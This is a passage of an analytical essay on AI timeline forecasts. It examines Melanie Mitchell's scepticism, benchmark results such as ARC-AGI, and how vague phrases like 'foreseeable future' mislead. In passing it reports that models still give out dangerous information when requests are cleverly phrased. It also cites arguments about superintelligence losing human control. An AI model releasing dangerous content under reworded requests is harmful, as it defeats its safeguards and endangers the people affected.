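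This is also the assumption on which Mitchell seems least settled. She told Riley in 2026 that she was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, but thought having one made learning more efficient. Three months later, in her Yale Review essay, she listed the lack of a body among the reasons training on language won't suffice. If a body only makes learning more efficient, companies may be able to compensate by spending more on data and computing power.

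### What text leaves out

Mitchell thinks common sense is the main thing machines lack. In the 2021 paper, she includes in it infants' basic grasp of space, time, cause and other people, as well as the ability to form abstract concepts and see analogies with past experience. Babies acquire much of their understanding by doing things and seeing what happens. She told The Hub that a lot of this knowledge never gets into language, so it isn't on Wikipedia or the other sites language models learn from.

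Mitchell sees a precedent in the expert systems of the 1980s. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public discussion with Narayanan at Princeton in early 2025, she recalled that engineers interviewed professionals such as doctors and tried to turn their expertise into rules. This failed because the professionals couldn't put much of what they knew into words. Language models have far more text to learn from. ChatGPT was reportedly trained on 5,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has encountered. Mitchell sees the need for so much text as a sign of how differently these models learn from humans.

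Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known reply, which Mitchell quotes in her Yale Review essay. He argued that a network has to learn about the world to predict text about it well. For instance, it could learn that glass is brittle from thousands of stories that mention someone sweeping up after dropping a tumbler, even if no one writes that fact down. Text may therefore contain a good deal of common sense indirectly, and the disagreement is about how much.

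One of Mitchell's examples shows how hard it is to settle whether human-level AI is far off by pointing at failures. At Princeton, she described asking ChatGPT for a picture of a room without an elephant. It produced a picture with an elephant and replied that there was none. Arvind Narayanan explained that a separate program drew the pictures and that the chatbot couldn't see them. He added that in the previous week or so Google and OpenAI had released models that drew pictures themselves and seemed not to have the problem. "I have to update my talk every three days now," Mitchell said. The failure came at least partly from the way engineers had joined two programs, though it had looked like a lack of common sense.

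Mitchell's description of models as passive learners from text is also out of date. Developers now train them on images too, and let them learn by trial and error on programming and mathematics problems. Mitchell acknowledges in the Yale Review essay that models get much extra training, and concludes that any internal picture of the world they have is unlike ours. That is probably true, but such a picture can still be good enough for most intellectual work.

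### How tests can mislead

Much of the case for early dates rests on test results, and Mitchell's Yale Review essay gives several reasons to discount them.

- **Memorised answers.** GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, so it had probably seen many of the earlier problems.
- **Fragile success.** Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice the first number, and five of the last batch are rather small. The answer is still 190, but the models they tested did substantially worse on problems like this.
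- **Right answers for the wrong reasons.** A network that classified skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors had more often put rulers next to malignant ones.
- **Tests made for people.** A person who passes the bar exam can usually do other things a lawyer does. A machine that has read most of the internet may pass without being able to do them.

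Mitchell proposes borrowing methods to evaluate AI from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't ask their subjects what they understand. In Quanta Magazine's podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she sets out six principles for this and discusses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Psychologists tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer and discovered that he had been picking up unintended cues from the people who questioned him.

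This is the best-supported part of her case. But the lesion classifier dates from 2018, GPT-4 from 2023, and the Apple results from models that are now several generations old. These examples show that a test can badly overstate what a machine understands, but not how large the overstatement is now.

### LeCun agrees about language models but not about the date

Yann LeCun also thinks language models are a dead end. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system that learns from language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it trained. Before the 2023 debate, he said such models could not plan.

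He co-wrote a more recent paper that makes a mathematical objection, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. The paper says that chatbots' errors "diverge exponentially with prediction length". In the simplest version of the argument, each piece of text has a probability $e$ of being wrong, and one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of getting through $n$ pieces without a mistake is then

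$$(1 - e)^n$$

If $e$ is one in a thousand, the chance is 37% for 1,000 pieces and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models often notice a wrong step and go back. If errors accumulated this way in practice, it would be hard to explain how METR's time horizons grew from minutes to many hours.

LeCun prefers world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, including in response to their own actions. Mitchell also thinks AI needs something like a world model to deal with novelty, and told Riley that language models don't "yet" have that capacity. But LeCun, by Byrnes's account, allowed that human-level AI might arrive in five to twenty years by another route. They agree about what is wrong with language models but differ about how long it will take to find something better, so an argument against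 language models isn't enough to show that human-level AI is far off.

### What the AAAI survey measured

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a 2025 report on the future of the field. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Sceptics often cite this figure as evidence that AGI is far away.

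The question was about a method, not a date. Suppose a respondent gives scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI within ten years. Suppose the respondent also thinks that, if scaling falls short, there is a 50% chance that someone will find the missing idea and use it to build AGI in the same ten years. (These numbers are invented.) The overall chance of AGI within the decade is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

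This person would be among the 76% and still think AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Bengio held a view like this in 2023.

What counts as a current approach is also unclear. Reasoning models were new in 2025, and some respondents might have counted them as a current approach while others saw them as a new idea. According to Slashdot's summary of a May 2025 article, sceptics such as Nick Frosst think human-level AI needs at least one big idea that nobody has had yet. The survey suggests that many researchers agree with him. Nobody can reliably predict when a big idea will come, which is a reason to be uncertain about the date more than to expect a late one.

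### Results on the ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests are a fairer challenge to Mitchell than exams are, because their designers wanted to measure the kind of ability she thinks machines lack. The original test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples, has to infer the rule that turns one grid into another, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers should help little.

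OpenAI's o3 did very well on the ARC test in December 2024. In her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, Mitchell asked what the result meant, and in October 2025 she argued for looking beyond accuracy when judging whether reasoning models form abstractions as people do. A solver can find a rule that happens to give the right grid without having the intended concept. By 2026 there was little accuracy left to gain. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first version. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026.

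ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, is interactive. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), an AI has to explore an unfamiliar environment, infer the goal, work out how the environment behaves and plan its actions, all without instructions in words. People can solve every environment. The scores in the first two rows of the table come from the ARC Prize Foundation's own reports.

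| Date | Model | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.5% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard software, the same for every developer |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Software that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests |

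The fairest score to compare with other models is 62.7%, because the standard software gives no developer a special advantage. Astra scored 37 points higher with the other software, which differs mainly in letting the model keep its earlier reasoning as it plays. On the standard version, then, it may often have failed because it lost track of what it had worked out. At Princeton, Mitchell had named memory of one's own experiences as something AI systems lacked. She was right that it mattered, but on this test engineers could largely make up for its absence with better software around the model.

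Developers may have trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 after learning what the test involved, which would make the scores weaker evidence of adaptability. Even so, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about half a year is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't learn how a new environment works.

AI has also produced new results in mathematics. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. A month later, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* credited Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He wrote that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines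 to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Mitchell already thought mathematics was among the easier things for machines, so these results are weaker evidence against her view than against the view that language models can only recombine what they have read.

### What still fails

Sceptics reply that even a perfect score on a benchmark would not show general ability. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio objects that using the same tests to build a system and to judge it is circular. The ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society notes that neither defined it or gave a test for it.

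Plenty of evidence from 2026 shows that AI's abilities remain uneven. In the Yale Review, Mitchell writes that models still confidently summarize books that don't exist, struggle when someone rewords a question, and give out dangerous information if a user phrases the request cleverly. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz still found AI "remarkably bad" at writing. In December, in *AI #197*, he judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be more intelligent but a step back on many forms of usefulness. He expects superhuman AI much sooner than Mitchell does, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

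Supporters of early dates accept some of this. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that in the spring of 2026 Brockman put progress towards AGI at 70% to 80% and expected it within a couple of years, though he said it would still be uneven. He thinks the lowest level of ability will rise until AI can do almost any intellectual task on a computer. Marcus, in the same article, says he has heard for 25 years that a little more data would fix the problem. He thinks the gains from scaling have already begun to fade. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence against this if he means progress in general, but weaker evidence if he means only the gains from making models bigger, because better training methods and software also contributed to the scores.

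Mitchell's more lasting objection is that a job is more than a set of separate tasks, because a worker has to see how the tasks fit together and adapt when something unexpected happens. She agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the work that is easiest to test tends to require these abilities least. Some researchers have started to test AI on messier work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a simulated vending-machine business, a group of AI agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Its host, Robert Wiblin, considers the gap between tidy tests and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

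Those trials could help to settle the dispute, and they suit Mitchell's argument better than more puzzles would. At present, though, her criticism of testing undermines confident late dates as well as early ones. If researchers can't measure how far machines are from general intelligence, they can't know that the distance is many decades. In 2019 she estimated roughly that, but her 2026 writing gives better reasons for doubting everyone's dates than for returning to her earlier one. She could make her prediction of a long wait easier to defend by saying in advance which result would change her mind, for instance an AI that ran the café at a profit for a year without human help.

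## What "foreseeable future" asserts when no number is given

When Mitchell wrote "many decades, if not centuries" in 2019, she gave her readers something they could eventually check. Nobody can check "not in the foreseeable future", the phrase her critics picked out after the Munk Debate, without first deciding how long the foreseeable future lasts. People who use the phrase about human-level AI could mean at least three things:

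- It will not arrive within a certain number of years, such as 10 or 30. The speaker has a cut-off in mind but leaves it out.
- It will not arrive within the period that people can predict reliably.
- It will not arrive within the period that people should be planning for.

These periods can have very different lengths even for the same subject. Meteorologists can forecast rain about ten days ahead, while a farmer planting fruit trees has to think about the next thirty years. If they both say there is no drought in the foreseeable future, they agree only about the next ten days or so.

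### One forecast, two cut-offs

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years and a 60% chance of arriving within thirty (these numbers are invented). If $T$ is the number of years until it arrives and $N$ is the unstated cut-off, the chance that "not in the foreseeable future" turns out to be true is

$$1 - P(T \le N)$$

The table spreads the probability evenly between the years the forecaster specified.

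| Unstated cut-off | Chance of arrival by then | Chance that the sentence is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 95% |
| 10 years | 10% | 90% |
| 20 years | 35% | 65% |
| 26 years | 50% | 50% |
| 30 years | 60% | 40% |

The sentence is well supported if "foreseeable future" means ten years, but probably false by the forecaster's own estimate if it means thirty. A listener who assigns the same probabilities might assume thirty years and object to the sentence, even though the two don't disagree about AI.

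The same problem arises with real forecasts. In the unconditional version of their 2026 forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. By these estimates, "AGI will not arrive in the foreseeable future" has roughly an 80% chance of being true if the speaker means 13 years and a 40% chance if the speaker means 39.

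The deadline also moves each time someone repeats the sentence. If the speaker means twenty years, the deadline is 2036 for a statement made in 2016 and 2046 for one made in 2026. If the speaker doesn't give the number, readers can't tell whether the second statement repeats the first prediction or postpones it by a decade.

### From "we cannot foresee it" to "it will not happen"

When "foreseeable future" means the period that can be reliably predicted, it is also easy to confuse two claims. "We cannot foresee human-level AI arriving" describes what forecasters know, while "We foresee that human-level AI will not arrive" is a prediction about the world and takes much more knowledge to support. Ordinary English makes it easy to slip from the first to the second through what linguists call neg-raising. A builder who says "I don't foresee any problems" usually means that there won't be any,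 just as "I don't think it will rain" usually means "I think it will stay dry".

Suppose a forecaster trusts predictions about AI only for the next five years and gives human-level AI a 3% chance of arriving in that time. Human-level AI is then not in the foreseeable future, if that means the period anyone can predict reliably. But the forecaster has said nothing about years six to thirty. If they have no idea what will happen in those years, it would be strange to give a probability close to zero, because that would imply knowing of an obstacle that will hold researchers up for another twenty-five years.

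Tegmark complained about this confusion before the 2023 debate. He told The Hub that people say they have no idea how soon superhuman AI will come and yet are sure it is far away. He was caricaturing his opponents, few of whom would put it so bluntly.

Reporters can create the same confusion when they paraphrase. TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia as saying that he didn't see any researchers with a reasonable ability to create "god AI", by which he meant AI that fully understands human language, molecules, proteins and physics. The quotation is about what researchers can do now. The article adds, in its own words, that such a system will not appear in the near future. Huang may well believe that too, but it doesn't follow from the quotation, because researchers who can't build something today may be able to build it in three years.

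A commenter on Byrnes's *Munk AI debate* made the point with an asteroid analogy. If astronomers couldn't calculate the chance of an impact until five years beforehand, and until then could say only that they couldn't rule it out, people would still treat the asteroid as a threat. Another commenter correctly objected that nothing could stop all the world's astronomers from doing the calculation, but the point still holds because AI forecasters really can't yet make the equivalent calculation.

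### Etzioni's survey of AAAI Fellows

The best-documented dispute over a phrase of this kind took place in 2016. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to show that experts did not share the worries of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. In March, the AAAI sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long-standing contributions to the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when the Fellows thought we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%.

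| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and wrote in MIT Technology Review that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" for 92.5% of the respondents. That total would count a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 together with one who thought it would never exist.

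The form of the question hides more disagreement, because each Fellow could choose only one answer and gave no probabilities. The invented forecaster from the table above gives a 47.5% chance of arrival within 25 years and a 52.5% chance of arrival later or never. Someone with these probabilities could reasonably have chosen "in more than 25 years", and Etzioni would have counted that answer as a belief that superintelligence was beyond the horizon, despite the almost even chance of earlier arrival.

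Stuart Russell was one of the Fellows who chose "in more than 25 years", and he was annoyed to find his answer used as evidence that he saw no threat. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that we should not ignore a catastrophe just because most experts expect it to be more than 25 years away, since the same reasoning would also justify ignoring climate change. They also pointed out that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was near. He had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close, and he thought the dates in his own surveys of experts gave too little weight to late arrival.

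Etzioni also didn't ask about danger. His only question was about timing, although the subtitle of his article said that few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat to humanity. Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers did ask, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad overall or an existential catastrophe.

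Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni could equally have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. That headline would have been unfair too, because expecting something after 2041 is different from thinking that nothing can prevent it. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom in the article and said that statements about risk should be based on data. He did not explain why 25 years should count as the horizon.

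He could have defended the phrase as a statement about the limits of prediction, since it is reasonable to think that nobody can forecast AI more than 25 years ahead. But then the survey would show only that most experts placed superintelligence in a period about which they could say little, which would not justify telling readers to stop worrying.

### Two official reports from 2016

In the same autumn, the Obama White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) gave the phrase's usual message in three versions of different strength. It defines general AI as a future system at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The main text describes a consensus among private-sector experts that such AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and the council's technology committee agrees.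 In the cover letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and chief technology officer, Megan Smith, call it "very unlikely" within 20 years. A footnote to the main text gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away.

If "decades" means at least two, the main text rules out general AI before October 2036. But 2030 was only 14 years away, so at least some experts disagreed with what the committee called a consensus. The cover letter is more careful because it names a period and doesn't claim certainty.

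The chance implied by "very unlikely" depends on the scale a reader applies. Under a 2015 directive, US intelligence analysts use those words for probabilities between 5% and 20%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses them for anything up to 10%. Holdren and Smith mentioned neither scale, so a reader could take them to mean 1% or 20%. A government might reasonably leave general AI out of its plans if the chance were 1%, but it could hardly justify doing so if the chance were 20%.

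The committee concluded that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", though it also wanted investment in longer-term research. One of its reasons was that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears are justified, because work on today's security, privacy and safety problems is the best preparation for the more extreme ones. This argument is more useful than calling the danger unforeseeable, because someone who disagrees can name a policy that would be worth adopting only if the fears were justified.

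Waiting until the danger is foreseeable would fail if some of the preparation takes longer than the time left. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, written by two advocates of research on AI risk and published by the World Economic Forum in 2014, made this argument. It said human-level AI was not likely within two decades, and its dates were later than those of most AI scientists. It still called for work to begin because it expected that making such systems safe would take several decades of research and coordination. If that work takes thirty years and the machines arrive in twenty-five, a government that waits until they are twenty years away will start in five years and finish ten years after they arrive.

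The other report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), is the first in a planned series from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Its panel of seventeen experts, including Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat". The panel thought that machines with self-sustaining long-term goals were unlikely "in the near future". It also wrote that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon "or probably even possible", which adds a claim about possibility to one about timing.

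This panel also used "foreseeable future," but to say how long it expected the cost of reliable machinery to restrict robots that deliver packages and clean offices to narrow commercial uses. The phrase is fairly clear here because the panel was asked to look ahead to 2030 and had just discussed improvements over the next fifteen years. A reader can fill in the number from that context, which people reading a newspaper quotation or listening to a debate usually can't do.

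### Recent uses

Some recent uses of "foreseeable future" are not about when AI will arrive. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that a superintelligent AI would recognise that it needs people "at least for the foreseeable future". It would depend on electricity, cooling, chips and technicians, so destroying humanity would destroy its own support. Putting a number on this claim would require estimating when machines could run power stations and chip factories without human help. That could be decades after superhuman AI arrives, or much sooner if the AI is good at designing robots. The article gives no estimate, and it does not say that superintelligence itself is far away.

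Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, did set a cut-off. In *AI will not "launch" again* (2026), she wrote on 13 September that AI would not "launch" in the next six months, that is, by mid-March 2027. She seems to have chosen six months with planning in mind, because she wanted readers to pay attention to the US congressional elections in November and to other crises already under way.

She sets a precise deadline for an event that she doesn't define precisely. She put "launch" in quotation marks because she rejects the idea of a single moment when AI takes off, and said that in a sense superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years people have had writing. It would be hard to decide in March 2027 what would have counted as a launch. Six months is also so short that many people who forecast early dates could agree with her. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, for instance, expect an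 automated AI researcher sometime in 2027, and more than nine months of that year fall after her deadline.

### How accountants and wildlife officials settled it

Other professions have had to decide what the phrase means because money or legal protection depended on it. Accountants normally prepare a company's accounts on the assumption that it will stay in business for the foreseeable future. IAS 1, the long-standing international standard, requires managers to look at least twelve months ahead from the end of the accounting period. American rules use one year from the date the company issues the accounts.

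The international standard sets twelve months as a minimum, so managers can't ignore a loan due in month fifteen that their company has no way of repaying. Such a short minimum works because the managers have to look again when the company publishes new accounts a year later. The same minimum would suit AI only if a year's warning were enough to prepare for human-level machines.

American wildlife law ties the phrase to prediction instead. The Endangered Species Act protects a species as "threatened" if it is likely to become endangered within the foreseeable future, and Congress left those words undefined. In 2009 the Interior Department's chief lawyer concluded that the period extends as far as officials can make reliable predictions. A 2019 regulation limited the foreseeable future to the period in which officials can reasonably determine that both the threats and the species' responses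 are likely. The agencies changed this in 2024 to the period in which they can make "reasonably reliable predictions" about both, and in November 2025 they proposed returning to the 2019 wording. Neither version requires officials to state the period in years.

Officials often put a number on the foreseeable future anyway, and the number varies. When the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear in 2008, it used 45 years. Four years later, another agency listed some populations of bearded seals using projections to 2100. Both decisions relied on forecasts of melting sea ice. So even officials who agree that the foreseeable future means the period of reliable prediction can choose end dates about half a century apart.

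Forecasters of AI have nothing as well tested as a climate model. Lifland moved his median date for an automated researcher by about three years within months, and METR still can't reliably measure the newest models' time horizons. By the standard of wildlife law, the foreseeable future of AI may be only a few years long. In the 2023 debate, Bengio's 90% range gave human-level AI only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, so by that standard he could have agreed with Mitchell that it was not in the foreseeable future. They would still have disagreed about the following fifteen years, which the phrase would not cover.

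The wildlife rule also excludes threats that nobody can predict when officials decide whether to list a species, so being unable to foresee harm has the same legal effect as foreseeing no harm. A law needs some default, and officials can reconsider a species when they know more. Anyone who applies the standard to AI needs to say whether there would be time to reconsider its risks after learning more.

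### How people read vague words

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered by accident how badly such words can mislead. In March 1951 his staff wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the people who had approved the estimate what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

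Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed attaching a numerical range to each common expression. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" about 7%, give or take 5. Analysts resisted the idea for years, partly because some thought numbers made their judgements look more scientific than they were.

Readers often misjudge probability words even when a published scale defines them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people read sentences from IPCC reports, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. Readers typically chose numbers much closer to 50%, even when they could consult the IPCC's definitions. Their 2014 study covering 24 countries found the same tendency almost everywhere, and also found that putting the numbers next to the words in the sentence helped.

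Wording can also change what people do when the probability is the same. In experiments published in 1999, Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people whether a friend with migraines should try a new treatment. Most of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help advised trying it, but only about a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain", although people translate the two expressions into similar numbers. Similarly, "human-level AI could arrive within ten years" and "human-level AI is not expected within ten years" can both describe a 10% chance, but they probably give an audience different ideas about whether to worry.

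Most of this research deals with words for probability. "Not in the foreseeable future" should be harder to interpret than such words, because the listener has to guess both how many years the speaker means and how sure the speaker is that the event won't happen in that time. One listener might hear "less than a 1% chance in 50 years" and another "less than a 50% chance in 10 years".

### Whether thirty years is foreseeable

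Byrnes thinks thirty years is well within the foreseeable future. In *Munk AI debate*, he notes that people routinely discuss the climate of 2053 or 2100, and that today's situation would be worse if governments had not invested in renewable energy research more than thirty years ago. City planners, infrastructure builders and people saving for retirement look about as far ahead. He also mentions a US military programme whose plans run into the 2080s.

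These examples are good replies to someone who uses "foreseeable future" to mean the period we should plan for. A 35-year-old doesn't know what the world will be like in thirty years, but paying into a pension is still sensible. Bengio made a similar argument when he told The Hub that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because countries had spent decades doing little about climate change.

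The examples are weaker against someone who uses "foreseeable future" to mean the period we can predict. Climate scientists can make fairly reliable projections for 2053 because they understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet and can model several levels of emissions. A city planner can count the children who will need jobs in twenty years because they have already been born. Forecasters have no such knowledge about AI in 2053, and Byrnes himself stresses how much can change. Thirty years before he wrote, deep learning was an obscure corner of the field and people boasted of home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. He opposes 99% confidence either that some advance in AI is more than thirty years away or that it is less.

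Byrnes's two points imply that thirty years is too far ahead to predict AI but close enough to plan for. Someone who says "not in the foreseeable future" therefore needs to make clear whether they mean the period they can predict or the period worth planning for.

### In defence of leaving the number out

Refusing to give a number can be more honest than inventing one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from a well-tested theory of how asteroids move. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases, and there is no tested theory of it. Forecasters therefore have only their personal judgement to rely on, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing it as a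 percentage makes it seem better supported than it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions helps much. To tell a forecaster who rightly says 1% from one who wrongly says 0.1%, we would need hundreds of comparable events. Among 300 of them, the first forecaster expects three to happen and the second expects none or one. We don't have 300 comparable possible catastrophes to check. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which a number from someone's intuition doesn't provide.

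Their argument is about the probability of extinction, and it applies less strongly to the date of human-level AI. The disputed probabilities for dates are mostly between 5% and 95%, where errors show up sooner than with very rare events. Forecasters also predict nearer milestones, such as the length of task AI will be able to complete by next year, and we can score those predictions. But nobody has a good record on thirty-year forecasts of technology, so a precise probability of human-level AI by 2056 deserves much of the suspicion they recommend.

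Bengio's forecasts give some support to their worry. He gave a 90% range for human-level AI and a separate 95% range for superhuman AI, but his own comments suggested he believed the 95% range should be wider. Commentators then repeated "five to twenty years" without any percentage.

Mitchell's defence, that nobody can say what AI will be like in 500 years, is simpler and surely right. She also told Griffiths that current systems have no desires and no agency of their own. But the disagreement in 2023 was about the decades in between, for which she offered only the phrase "any near future". Hardly anyone was claiming that GPT-4 could take over the world or asking about the year 2523.

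She could have covered that period without pretending to know more than she did. She could have said, for example, "I'd put it below one in ten within twenty years, and I have no view beyond that", which gives a cut-off and a probability and makes clear where her knowledge ends. Someone who finds even "one in ten" too exact can say "somewhere between 2% and 20%". Holdren and Smith came close to this in 2016 with "very unlikely" and "the next 20 years". A rough number avoids false precision, which comes from adding digits or narrowing a range beyond what the evidence supports.

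Rough numbers may also contain more information than their critics expect. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues studied nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasts to a few broad categories, like those that analysts express in words, made them less accurate. But most of the questions had answers within about a year, so this doesn't show that anyone can tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance over three decades.

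Byrnes also replies to what he sees as Mitchell's demand for tested mathematical models. Suppose astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships coming closer to Earth every year. Nobody could use past data to calculate the probability that the aliens would wipe us out, but "negligible" would clearly be wrong. The example shows that we can sometimes reject an estimate without knowing the right one. It doesn't help much with AI dates, because the astronomers can see that the fleet is getting closer, while Mitchell questions whether human-level AI is getting closer at any meaningful speed.

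A government that postpones preparation because human-level AI isn't foreseeable is acting as if the probability were low enough to justify waiting, even if its officials refuse to give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that it should choose policies that make sense whatever the probability, as the White House committee recommended. That works unless two such policies compete for the same money, or a policy, such as a pause in AI development, is justified only if human-level AI is likely to arrive soon.

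### "Soon", "could" and "a few years"

People who expect AI early use equally vague language. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as writing that systems which "start to point to AGI are coming into view". Those systems could still be a long way off, and they could point to AGI without being close to it. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, says that "superintelligence is arriving", but he doesn't say when he expects it to exist. The only period he mentions is the next year, when he thinks people's actions will matter most.

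Tegmark used both vague and more definite wording in one interview in September 2026. He told CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that we are "so close" to being outsmarted, without saying how close. He also put the probability that people will lose control "in the next few decades" at well above 50% if companies race to build superintelligent robots without any restraint. That estimate includes a probability, a condition and a rough period, which might be 20 years or 40. CBS News also reports that the AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years. That range has clear ends but no probability, so it is unclear how confident the group is that superintelligence will emerge within ten years.

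"Could" is particularly easy to misread. Teigen and Petra Filkuková studied similar words in *Can > Will* (2013). They showed people a range of outcomes, such as how long different batteries lasted, and asked them to complete a sentence about how long a battery "can" last. People tended to choose the most extreme value. Yet people who read such a sentence thought the outcome was fairly probable. So a speaker may use "could" for the most extreme outcome in a forecast, while the audience takes it as close to a best guess.

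Fortune quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". He may have meant the earliest year he considered realistic, with most of his probability on later years, or a year close to his median estimate. Either way, the statement remains true if 2026 ends without AGI, because it claims only that AGI could arrive by then. If he had given a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, the absence of AGI by then would have counted slightly against his forecast, and a reader in 2025 would have known how seriously to take the date.

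## How past forecasts of AI have turned out

Forecasts that give a date can be checked, and every one that put human-level AI in a year now past has been wrong, unless one accepts the few claims that it already exists. AI has recently tended to reach smaller milestones, such as a score on a particular test, sooner than forecasters expected.

### Simon and the other early optimists

The best-known failed forecast is from Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Lists such as *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* date the claim to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources, dates it to 1960. Machines had not reached that level by 1980 or 1985, the two possible deadlines.

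Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's claim, because in the same passage Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. This is only a partial defence, because comparative advantage means that people keep the jobs in which the machines' lead is smallest, even if the machines are better at everything. Simon could expect people to go on driving earth-movers and still believe that a machine could do it. He distinguished what machines could do from what employers would use them for, and his date for what they could do was far too early.

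I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, revised his dates several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those 11 years his central date moved about 15 years later, from 20 years away to 24.

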